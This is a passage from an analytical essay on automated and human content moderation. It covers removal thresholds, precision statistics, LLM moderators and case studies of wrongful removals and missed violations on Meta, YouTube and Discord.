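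Platforms can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Suppose that F = M, and that reducing a post's visibility prevents 70% of the harm from a violation but does a permitted post 20% of the damage that removal would. Reducing visibility then does the least expected harm when p is between about 0.22 and 0.73. The Mill Road post falls within that range, but the 20% figure may be too low for it. If reduced visibility keeps the neighbours from seeing the shopkeeper's warning tonight, it is nearly as bad as deletion.

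Meta often takes this option with graphic material. During the same six months in the European Union, Meta reduced the visibility of 284,781 items of violent and graphic content on Facebook, all automatically, and removed 26,177. It received 47,845 complaints about such reductions and reversed 28,143 reductions, although some complaints and reversals may relate to earlier decisions. Those who complain are probably not typical, so we can't infer that most of the reductions were mistakes.

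### Giving the policy to a language model

An LLM can give a second opinion on posts that a classifier has flagged, or replace the classifier. Hendrix notes that when Zuckerberg announced the changes, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company was already using LLMs for second opinions on some content before acting on it.

The model works from the written policy, so a platform that decides to permit warnings about other people's violence can add a sentence to that policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining a classifier. OpenAI has advertised this advantage, claiming that GPT-4 could "adapt instantly to policy updates" (quoted in Boicel, 2024, *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*).

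An LLM can also use context that a simpler classifier would probably miss. If the replies to the Mill Road post say "thanks, closing early", the model may infer that readers took it as a warning. But the platform has to supply those replies. It could also supply the author's profile and earlier posts, although these may not mention the shop. Information about local events is harder to get. If the marchers chose their route an hour ago, the news won't be in the model's training data, and a search may not find it.

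Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, raise the same problem. Boicel argues that a model can't properly apply a rule about them without information on whether the speaker belongs to the group. In her tests, GPT-4 responded to a quotation from a Malcolm X speech with a content warning and no explanation, but it did give an explanation when shown a screenshot of the same quotation. Boicel describes the tests as unscientific, and newer models may well treat the two formats alike. But a better model would still lack information about who was speaking. To provide it, the platform might have to collect or guess users' ethnicity or sexuality, which many users would have good reason to resent.

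Earlier human choices still influence moderation when a platform uses an LLM. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times, Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. Such a model reflects both the written policy and the reviewers' habits, which may conflict. If reviewers were stricter about a phrase than the policy requires, changing the policy's wording may not fully undo what the model learned from them.

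The policy's wording still sets a threshold. An instruction to remove anything that "may" incite violence will catch more posts than an instruction to remove only what "clearly" does. The choice of word takes the place of F/(F + M), even if nobody has considered how harmful each of the two mistakes is. Given how sensitive models were to wording in Libert and colleagues' study, even a minor edit to the policy could move this hidden threshold.

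The answers that the instructions allow also matter. If the model may return only "remove" or "keep", its output cannot show that the decision depends on who wrote the Mill Road post. A third option, such as "refer to a person" or "ask the author", would make that possible.

The most visible change is that an LLM can explain its decision. It might write that "be ready for them" urges readers to confront the marchers, and the shopkeeper could then reply that she was telling people to close early. If she were given only a score of 0.6, she wouldn't know what interpretation to dispute.

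However, the explanation may not describe the process that produced the decision. An LLM produces its answer piece by piece, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Even when the explanation comes first, the burnt-out shop in the photograph may have influenced the verdict more than the sentence the model mentions. Running the model again with a different photograph would help show whether it did.

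Meta credits LLMs with reducing adult nudity on Facebook. Its estimate of the prevalence of such content fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta also says, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), that in one test LLMs were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. These results are useful, but both tasks depend mostly on recognising what a post or account shows, so the results offer little evidence about how LLMs handle posts whose meaning depends on facts the model doesn't have.

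### Referring the post or leaving it alone

Meta's systems also select posts for human review, giving priority to those that could cause serious harm, are spreading quickly or seem likely to break a rule. The Mill Road post could cause serious harm but may have few readers, so its place in the queue depends on how Meta weighs these factors. This is another moral choice, because it affects who waits longer for a review.

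A reviewer who knows the language and the region may still not know the situation on a particular street. Often only the person who wrote the post can explain its purpose. The Oversight Board wants platforms to let people explain the context of a post when they appeal, for example that they were condemning something or raising awareness. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the explanation was believable, since an organiser could falsely claim to have been warning the neighbours.

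If no system acts on the post and no reviewer removes it, it stays up unless someone reports it. Meta says that in the European Union, human reviewers handle all formal notices from users that content on Facebook is illegal, except duplicates, which receive the original decision. This review helps with the Mill Road post only if somebody sends a notice before the evening.

### Why rare violations lead to many wrongful removals

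A system can handle almost every post correctly and still get more than half of its removals wrong. Suppose users publish one million posts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) break the rules. The system correctly removes 900 of these violations (90%) and wrongly removes 999 of the 999,000 permitted posts (0.1%). Enforcement precision, the share of removals that are correct, is therefore 900 out of 1,899, or about 47%.

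The system made the right decision on 99.89% of all posts. But its precision is low because permitted posts outnumber violations so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces more wrongful removals than correct ones. To reach 90% precision while still catching 900 violations, it could wrongly flag only about one permitted post in 10,000.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 1% of the posts broke the rules, the same system would correctly remove 9,000 posts and wrongly remove 990. Its precision would be about 90%, even though it would be no better than before at telling posts that break the rules from posts that don't.

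Real violations can be about as rare as in the first example. Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity less than half that. The comparison is rough because Meta measures how often people see violating content, not how many posts contain it.

Unrest could raise or lower precision. More people would write real threats, which would tend to raise it, but more would also write warnings that look like threats.

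### What Meta's precision figures measure

Meta first published its overall enforcement precision for the third quarter of 2025, reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By the end of the first half of 2026, it put the figures at around 91% and 92%. These are much better than the 47% in the example, but they still mean that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong.

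For the third quarter of 2025, Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure counts the same mistakes as the 10% error rate, but as a share of all content instead of all removals. Most of that content is posts that nobody would think of removing, such as holiday pictures and birthday wishes. For someone whose post has been removed, the share of removals is the better guide to how likely it is that Meta made a mistake.

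Meta's announcement gave percentages but no number of wrongful removals. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, says the company reported more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total over the quarter. The Facebook count is plausible because, at a precision of 90%, it implies about 365 million removals, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter.

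An overall average can hide serious problems with a particular rule. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision, and 10 million posts for incitement with 50% precision. Half of the incitement removals are wrong, but overall precision is still about 94%. To avoid this problem, Meta calculates precision separately for different kinds of violation before it adds up the mistakes. The figure for incitement would be much more useful than the overall one to anyone concerned about the Mill Road post.

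Errors may also vary by language. In the European Union, Meta later restored 5.9% of the Slovenian Facebook content it had acted on automatically, compared with 10.7% for English, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. The company warns that some restored posts did break the rules and that some mistakes never get corrected. A low rate could mean the system works well or few people appeal.

Precision doesn't count missed violations, so a platform can improve it by removing only the most obvious cases. Social Media Today objected on these grounds to Meta's presentation of the 2025 figures as a success. It argued that fewer removals naturally mean fewer wrongful ones, and that users were seeing more bullying because Meta's detection of it had fallen by 20%. The fall in detection doesn't prove that users saw more bullying. Meta did report that bullying had become more common on Facebook, but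 attributed this largely to a change in how reviewers label the samples.

Precision is also measured against the platform's own rules, however bad they are, and those rules change. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, points out that Meta's rule changes of January 2025 altered what counts as a violation, so later figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. When a platform starts to allow an insult it used to forbid, removing that insult counts as a mistake, although the person targeted may be hurt just as much.

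Finally, Meta checks its own decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's labellers examine a sample of the content it has acted on and decide whether each item broke its policies. Sometimes two people check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. This should catch careless mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that all three share. If reviewers wrongly believe that "be ready for them" is always a threat, their labels will train the classifier to remove it. The labellers who check those removals may believe the same thing, and would then count them all as correct.

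## Which moderation errors come from missing judgement?

Precision figures show how often removals are wrong, but not why. To explain a wrongful removal, somebody has to reconstruct what the system received, what rule it applied and what happened afterwards. Outsiders can do this for only a handful of cases, usually because the Oversight Board investigated or because bad publicity made a company explain what happened. These cases can show how moderation fails, but not how common each kind of failure is.

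The test from the photograph of the wounded child is whether sound moral reasoning would have led to a different decision, given the same information and the same rule. This helps to separate failures of judgement from failures of recognition, rule and process.

### Footage from two wars

In 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and the system removed many that Syrian activists and monitoring groups had uploaded to document the war. YouTube restored some of them after complaints. An armed group may film an execution to frighten people, and a monitoring group may upload the same footage so a court can one day use it. The frames are identical, so only the title, the description and the channel's other videos indicate why someone uploaded it.

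If the system considered those details and still removed the monitoring groups' videos, its judgement failed. If it scored only the frames, a wise editor who saw nothing else might have done no better, and YouTube's mistake was to base removals on that score. Outsiders don't know enough about the system to tell which explanation is right.

The removals also did damage that an appeal can't always repair. In a 2019 paper with Witness and Syrian Archive, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, studied how automated enforcement of extremism rules affects human rights documentation. A year later, Human Rights Watch warned that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears in this way. In a war, an uploader may be unable to appeal because they are dead, detained or unable to log in. YouTube could have reduced the loss by hiding suspect footage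 from the public and keeping a copy for investigators.

Similar mistakes happened on Meta's platforms during the war in Gaza. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its automated systems needed to remove a post as a likely violation. This makes sense if missed violations have become more harmful, because the threshold F/(F + M) falls as M rises, where F is the harm of a wrongful removal and M is the harm of a missed violation. But a war also makes wrongful removals more harmful, since more people are posting evidence, warnings and pleas for help. If F and M both double, the threshold should stay the same.

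The Al-Shifa hospital video was one of the posts Meta's systems removed in this period. Meta corrected the error only after the Board took the case, restoring the video behind a warning screen. The appeal involved a process failure, and the removal was also a judgement failure if the system had analysed the caption condemning the strike.

The Board ruled at the same time on a video of a woman begging her captors not to kill her as they took her hostage on 7 October. The person who posted it on Facebook wanted people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta's rules then forbade footage of identifiable victims of the attack, whatever the poster's purpose, and Meta removed the video. The ban had a moral basis, because hostage-takers want such footage to spread and it humiliates the person in it. Within weeks, Meta decided that the public interest was stronger when a post condemned the kidnapping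 or raised awareness of it, and it restored the video with a warning. The original removal was a failure of the rule, because a conscientious moderator bound by its first version would also have removed the video.

### Mistaking what a picture shows

Meta's nudity classifier removed a breast cancer post from Instagram in Brazil that was part of a campaign called Pink October. According to the Oversight Board, the post combined eight photographs of symptoms in a single pink image, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "clusters". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, which Meta generally prohibited but allowed for educational and medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case.

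The rule therefore gave the right answer, and the classifier was correct about the nudity. The removal was a failure of recognition rather than judgement. Anyone who reads Portuguese could see the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture, but the system apparently hadn't extracted them, so it couldn't take them into account. A conscientious moderator who was told only that an image contained five uncovered nipples would probably have removed it too.

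In July 2021, Meta improved Instagram's ability to pick up text and other signals related to breast cancer, which didn't require the system to understand why cancer awareness matters. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 items to human reviewers that Meta would previously have removed automatically. Reviewers may still have removed some of them, so the change prevented at most 2,500 wrongful removals in that period.

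Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, made a cruder mistake in 2026. Its safety system compares uploads with databases of known harmful material. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, the system began flagging pictures of chessboards, tables, game textures and the grey-and-white grid that represents a transparent background in May. Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 people over about two months, and another 200 in the final weekend before it found and fixed the fault. Users had complained on X and Reddit that Discord had suspended them just for uploading grids. The company admitted the error and began restoring the accounts.

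Several users suspected that Discord's tools had become more sensitive to grids because people had used grid patterns to hide sexual images, including images of child abuse, from automated detection. This is only a guess, but attempts to catch more violations typically also flag more innocent pictures.

Recognising that a chessboard is harmless doesn't require moral reasoning. A person who believed the picture showed child abuse would also have acted against the account, and would have been right to. Discord had planned for false matches by having a human moderator check flagged content, but a bug made the system ban the accounts immediately, which turned a recognition failure into a process failure. The check might have prevented nearly all of these bans, because even a hurried moderator can recognise a chessboard.

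### One bad entry in a matching bank

Meta wrongly added a Colombian political cartoon about police brutality to one of its matching banks. The system then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform, including one posted by a user who later appealed to the Oversight Board. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that 215 people appealed the removals and 98% succeeded. Even so, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

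Whoever added the cartoon may have misjudged it or not understood that it was satire. The matching system made neither mistake because it processed only a fingerprint, so giving it better morals would not have changed the result.

More strikingly, Meta accepted about 211 times that it had removed the cartoon wrongly, but each time it reversed only that removal and didn't fix the cause. The next person to post the cartoon lost it too, and people who didn't appeal presumably never got their posts back. Meta now says it reviews a bank entry when an unusual number of people appeal, which it failed to do here. The Board also asked Meta to publish the banks' error rates for each policy, since a mistaken entry can silence criticism of the state on a large scale.

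### Bans without an explanation

When a platform disables an account, the owner loses past posts, contacts and sometimes a livelihood. In November 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users reported sudden suspensions. Infostart's *Bosszantó hiba* (2025) describes Hungarian users who received a suspension notice when they sent friends ordinary links on Messenger to a T-shirt, a grill or a page about pinball. Meta's system had apparently classed the links as risky. Some social media managers lost access to their clients' pages as well as their own accounts. Users had 180 days to appeal before Meta permanently deleted an account. Meta granted some appeals within an hour, but other users waited many hours.

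If the users' reports are accurate, this was a recognition failure, and the appeal worked as it should for some of them. A security system has good reason to act quickly against a dangerous link, because a stolen account can send it to hundreds of people within minutes. A fast, reversible suspension may therefore be better than a slower decision that is more often correct.

An accusation is harder to reverse. In its ban notices, Meta accused some of the people it wrongly banned in 2025 of child sexual exploitation, and it later restored some of their accounts. Both losses in the threshold formula are enormous here, because missing a real offender leaves children in danger and a false accusation can ruin an innocent person's reputation and family life. No threshold makes both risks small. It helps more to separate the actions, so that the platform blocks a suspect image at once but has a trained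 person look at it before anyone disables the account or names the offence.

In other cases, even the people affected can't tell what went wrong. Women Help Women, a Dutch organisation that provides information about abortion, lost its Facebook page over an alleged breach of the rules on prescription drugs. Its director, Kinga Jelinska, told reporters, "We don't even know which post it was about," according to Wells's article in the magazine Attitude, *LGBTQ+ and abortion organisations claim Meta is silencing their accounts*. Meta later restored the page, Cooperativa reported in *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025). The system might have mistaken advice for a sale, or it might have understood the post and misapplied the rule, but nobody outside Meta can tell without the post. The missing explanation was a process failure, because a person can't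 contest an accusation without knowing what it refers to. The Oversight Board complained about unclear rules on disabling accounts in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* (June 2026).

### What the collected reports can show

More than 50 organisations, including Women Help Women, reported removals or restrictions in late 2025. Many of them work on abortion or LGBTQ+ rights. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship of movements for gender and social justice, recorded 81 account removals or severe restrictions in 2024, 210 in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.

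The figures of 210 and 657 cases that news reports often compare don't cover the same platforms. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), all 210 cases were on Meta's platforms, but only 514 of the 657 were. The monthly number of recorded cases on Meta's platforms therefore rose almost fivefold, from about 17 to about 86.

This may reflect a real increase in takedowns. It may also reflect the publicity at the end of 2025, from which many more people would have learned where to report a case. The category may have widened as well. Geese's *How Meta/Instagram is silencing progressive voices* describes a press conference at which Repro Uncensored's founder, Martha Dimitratou, spoke of more than 500 "cases of platform censorship" in 2026. That phrase could include milder measures than the removals and severe restrictions of 2025. The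 counts are collections of reports, not a sample of Meta's decisions. As Infobae points out, they don't establish that every decision was wrong or that AI caused each suspension.

We also can't tell from the counts whether Meta treats political groups unequally. Repro Uncensored monitors particular movements, so we would need similar records from conservative groups, churches or gun clubs to know whether they fare better. Meta denied any bias in a statement that Wells quotes, saying that "any claims of enforcement based on group affiliation or advocacy are baseless", and repeated the denial in November 2026. According to the Italian news site Key4biz, Meta staff who spoke to The Guardian said that automation might help explain some of the large-scale takedowns, but they didn't rule out political considerations.

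In the same records, Repro Uncensored knew of an appeal in 296 cases but could document an answer in only 98, and it isn't clear whether a person wrote any of those answers. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh found a similar pattern in 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025. Nearly half of the 2,828 appeals it submitted for users received no response, according to Hamit (2026) in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*. The group didn't conclude that Meta had deliberately censored individuals, but it argued that isolated errors couldn't explain so many repeated restrictions. People with unresolved cases are more likely to contact such groups, so the response rate for all users is probably higher. But 7amleh submitted these appeals itself, so it knew which ones went unanswered.

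### The No Kings suspension

On 17 October 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, the No Kings Coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events to protest against President Donald Trump and encourage early voting. Its Instagram account disappeared at about 1.30 pm New York time. The public could see it again after about 90 minutes, but the organisers didn't regain full access until 5.33 pm.

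Meta apologised and called the suspension an error. TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* reported that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed an automated response to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he instead said that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. Meta's security system had classified this as bot traffic, and an automated review reversed the suspension about an hour later. Stone didn't say who had been running the tool.

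The coalition objected, in The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*, that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. This is a good reply to Meta's first explanation but not to the second, which concerned reading. Neither explanation addresses the coalition's other complaint, that people had trouble finding No Kings and early-voting content across Meta's platforms. Only Meta has the records that could settle the matter.

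If the second explanation is correct, the system correctly detected that software was doing the reading, but this should not have led to a political movement being taken offline. Meta could have slowed the requests or blocked the tool and left the account visible. If the system received only a traffic log, the fault lay mainly with the rule that punished fast reading so severely. If it also had information about whose account it was and what was happening that day, choosing suspension was a failure of judgement.

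The Oversight Board also said that the account should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for certain accounts, and that this would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The Board couldn't see why Meta's election work hadn't led to a much quicker resolution. The mistake happened at the peak of the protests, so the hour it took to correct probably mattered more than it would have for an ordinary mistake.

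### What stays up

Posts that wrongly stay up rarely attract as much attention as wrongful removals, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain. In November 2025, a Facebook user shared a digitally created picture of a bearded man in a kippah laughing with a horned devil. The caption claimed that Jews enable every "evil force on this planet" and blackmail politicians and the media. Another user reported the post, but Meta left it up until the Oversight Board raised the case in 2026, according to the Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*.

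The rule expressly forbids claims that Jewish people control political or media institutions, so it wasn't to blame, and the caption's meaning was clear. The Board didn't specify whether a reviewer or a model considered the caption and decided to keep the post, which would be a judgement failure, or an automated system closed the report before anything had assessed the caption, which would be a process failure. Meta now relies more on users' reports, and less on its own detection, for hateful conduct and many other violations, so failing to act on a report matters more than it used to.

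An earlier post in Polish was harder to interpret. It showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves and spring cleaning. In their profile, the user admitted to being transphobic. The Board read the post as a call for transgender people to kill themselves and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. It blamed Meta's enforcement, including automated systems that had missed these clues, and found no fundamental problem with the policy.

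This is the clearest judgement failure among the cases. No single clue is alarming, and a shop might well post a picture of a striped curtain in spring. Someone has to notice that the colours, the pun and the profile belong together, which is the moral sensitivity that Snoswell and colleagues describe. Making that connection also requires knowledge of Polish and of how people disguise hatred, so better recognition would have helped too. A system that searched every joke for a hidden threat would mistakenly remove a few harmless posts.

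Two investigations suggest that platforms miss straightforward violations as well as puzzling ones. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of them, and in 20 cases replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Before Brazil's election in October 2026, Amnesty International submitted 15 advertisements containing election disinformation to Facebook, whose checks let more than half through. The group made sure none of them went live, according to Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026).

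Both groups chose their own material, and the ADL's idea of extremism may be broader than Meta's rules. The low removal rate therefore mixes missed violations with posts that Meta permits. The 20 unreviewed reports are process failures under any definition of extremism, because moral skill can't help with a report that nobody reviews.

### How many errors moral competence would have prevented

The table leaves out the wider account bans, because too little is known about what the systems received.

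| Case | Kind of failure | Would a morally competent system have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian war footage | Judgement or rule, then process | Yes, if it took in titles and channels |
| Al-Shifa video | Process, possibly judgement | Yes, if it took in the caption |
| Hostage video | Rule | No |
| Breast cancer post | Recognition | No |
| Discord's grids | Recognition, then process | No |
| Colombian cartoon | Process, after a wrong entry in the bank | No |
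| No Kings account | Rule and process, possibly judgement | Yes, if it knew whose account it was |
| Polish curtain post | Judgement | Probably |
| Antisemitic image | Judgement or process | Yes, if it assessed the caption |

Moral competence would probably have prevented one of the nine errors, and might have prevented four others if the system had also had the right information. Preventing two of the remaining four required better recognition, and preventing a third required a better rule. The last was the cartoon case, where the matching bank needed to be updated after successful appeals.

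Process failures appear in at least five of the nine cases, but this overstates how common they are. The Board usually hears from users only after Meta's own appeal process has failed them, so errors that Meta corrects promptly seldom reach the Board. Recognition failures are more common than the cases suggest, because nobody investigates a single wrongly flagged chessboard. Discord's error became news because it affected thousands of people.

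The four uncertain cases also show why asking for better judgement first can be misleading. A system can't weigh a caption it never receives, however well it reasons. Given the caption, a classifier that reliably separated condemnation from praise might have kept the Al-Shifa video up without understanding why the difference matters. Moral performance would have been enough in any one of these cases. Moral competence becomes more valuable when a post differs from anything in the training data, as the curtain pun probably did.

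LLMs might help with this group of errors because they can process captions, replies and profiles together. After Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced models, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the models could protect people from wrongful removals if they met Meta's goals, but that they also carried risk. The models could do little about the cartoon while Meta's bank removed every copy before a model processed it. In that case, a much simpler program that counted successful appeals and suspended the bank entry after the tenth would have been enough.

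## Do human moderators decide better?

The fair comparison for a platform's AI is the people who moderate posts for a living, not the thoughtful editor who considered the photograph of the wounded child. The editor had time, background information and several options, while moderators often have none of these. Many work for contractors, screening one item after another under rules that someone else wrote.

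### What the job is like

The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* draws on interviews with 13 professional moderators. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Kevin, screens TikTok videos from across sub-Saharan Africa for a contractor. He decides whether footage of killings, mutilation and accidents involving children stays up. He took the job to spare other people the kind of violent videos that had appeared in his own YouTube recommendations. He now plans to leave, and says he and his colleagues suffer from "real depression".

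His experience fits a wider pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that moderators are harmed both by repeated exposure to disturbing material and by employers who treat them as expendable. Critics have called SAMA, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, a "sweatshop", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

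Moderators also work to quotas. Michael Nkoko, who used to moderate for a Meta contractor, had to answer a set number of tickets each day, even when mistaken automated removals caused a surge in appeals. If the quota were 600 items in an eight-hour shift, a moderator who took no breaks would have 48 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a caption but not to find out what happened in the event it describes.

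Language makes moderation harder. Kevin knows about half a dozen languages, but no workforce covers every dialect and slang term on a global platform. Facebook failed to remove posts that contributed to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, and Dai and colleagues note that researchers have traced this failure partly to a lack of staff and attention for less widely used languages. Even moderators who share a language can disagree about a post, as Meta's labellers sometimes do.

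### How much judgement the rules leave

Kevin describes reviewing a video of a fight by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the person raised a hand, whether it came down at a particular speed, whether the other person seemed badly injured, and whether there was blood. He believes the company uses his answers to train the AI that will replace him. None of the questions he lists is about self-defence or why someone posted the video. A moderator's moral judgement would not change the answers, because the people who wrote the questions had already decided which facts mattered.

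Other decisions require more understanding, but not always more moral reasoning. One moderator said that AI reliably detects skimpy underwear but misses the exception for someone standing near water. A person watching a stream of the video game Call of Duty can usually tell that "I'm going to kill you" is part of the game. People do better in these cases because they understand the situation well enough to apply the rule correctly.

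Moral reasoning matters most when a rule uses a vague term, such as "glorify", or when its authors didn't foresee the case. A human moderator can then consider what the rule is for, and perhaps refer the post to someone with the authority to make an exception. But moderators often have little chance to do this, because they have quotas to meet and a referral takes longer than approving or removing the post.

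TikTok says its human moderators now focus more on complex tasks that depend heavily on context. If so, hard cases make up more of their work, and simply comparing their error rates with those of automated systems would make them look worse than they are.

Twelve of the 13 moderators said their AI tools made the job harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time, and Kevin put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video, the system flagged a car's low fuel gauge instead of its speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. These estimates come from people whose jobs the tools threaten, and they concern systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence that some tools worked badly than of how often such tools fail in general.

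### Meta replaces its reviewers

In a report quoted by WYSU (2025), Meta said that LLMs were beginning to exceed human performance in "select policy areas". In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its existing methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Meta has paid companies such as Accenture for moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

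Meta reported that in early tests the AI systems caught twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The company said they could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. People would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

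By June, the Financial Times was reporting a much faster change. LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Summaries of the report differ on when LLMs reached half, with The Decoder giving 2025, while Omni's *Meta hårdsatsar på att låta AI sköta moderering* says "so far this year", meaning 2026. The later date seems more likely because in March 2026 Meta was still describing early tests and a future rollout.

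The motive is also in dispute. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. In its tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Insiders replied that the company was moving too fast, had too few performance measures, and was still removing or hiding harmless posts.

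Employees repeated these complaints to The Guardian in November. Infobae reports that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size. Staff said the AI often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English. One employee told the newspaper that even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. The employees spoke anonymously, and some may fear for their jobs, but they also see mistakes that outsiders never hear about.

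Meta answered with the same two figures, 13% and 10%. Both sides could be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average while making it harder for people to get the rest corrected.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Infobae points out that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran its tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that no one independent of Meta has verified the results.

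On the most straightforward reading of the claim, the AI finds 10% more violations than human reviewers and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals on the same sample. If the reviewers remove 1,000 posts from a large sample, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, the AI removes 990 correctly and 87 wrongly. Precision rises modestly, from 90% to about 92%. But if the AI is so cheap and fast that Meta uses it on three times as many similar posts, it wrongly removes 261 posts, compared with the reviewers' 100.

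An average can also hide a decline for some users. Suppose that 80% of the test posts are in English and 20% are in other languages, and that people make mistakes on 10% of both. The AI makes mistakes on 8% of the English posts and 11.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 11.5% = 8.7%,

which is 13% lower than the human rate. Yet speakers of the other languages now face 15% more mistakes than before. This is only an example, but it shows that Meta's figure and its employees' complaint about languages are compatible.

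The gains probably also differ by type of violation. In Meta's earlier test on sexual solicitation, the AI reduced mistakes by over 60%. If the tests are comparable, an average reduction of 13% means the AI did much less well in other areas, and it may have done worse than people in some. A count of mistakes also doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

We would also need to know who the human reviewers were and who decided the correct answers. An AI that beats a contractor who has 48 seconds per post is useful to a platform that employs such contractors, but it might not beat a regional specialist who has ten minutes. If similar contractors wrote the answer key, it might also contain the misunderstandings that Meta's models learned from past decisions.

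The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, saw benefits in the change, including better moderation in languages with few resources and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also asked for more assessment of the systems, openness about the findings and independent oversight. Even if the AI made slightly more mistakes than human reviewers, a platform might reasonably use it on videos of torture so that fewer people had to watch them.

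### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let automated systems remove more videos without human review. Its transparency reports show that it removed about 6 million videos in the first quarter, most of them before the change, and more than 11 million in the second.

Appeals roughly doubled, to about 325,000. YouTube reinstated around 50% of the videos in these appeals, compared with about 25% in the previous quarter. As a share of all removals, reinstatements rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The true error rate was probably higher in both quarters, because many people never appeal.

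YouTube had also changed its threshold, so this was not a direct comparison between people and software. For sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy in order to miss fewer harmful videos. In terms of the earlier formula, it treated a missed violation as worse relative to a wrongful removal. Human reviewers with the same instruction would also have removed more permitted videos. The technology was older as well, so we can't tell from this episode how an LLM would have done.

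The reviewers had kept YouTube from removing many videos that its classifiers had wrongly flagged. Without them, YouTube had to choose between leaving more harmful videos up and removing more innocent ones, and uploaders had to find the wrongful removals themselves.

### Independent tests of the models

Researchers outside the platforms can test moderation models on public data, although they rarely test professional moderators on the same posts. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, combined ten collections of text that people had labelled, about 263,000 items in all, and converted the labels to "safe" or "unsafe". They scored each model with F1, which combines precision (P) with the share of violations caught, or recall (R):

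F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77 out of a possible 1, averaged over the safe and unsafe categories, while Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.74 and Google's ShieldGemma 0.61. The first two had done considerably better on hate speech that an LLM had written for testing, which suggests that artificial examples are easier to classify than real posts. Llama Guard classified as safe some posts that demanded immigrants be sent back where they came from.

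The researchers' own model, SafePhi, scored 0.89, but they had trained it on other items from the same ten collections. On a separate collection of tweets, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.73 for the OpenAI tool. SafePhi had apparently learned how particular groups of people label posts, which only partly overlaps with learning to recognise harm.

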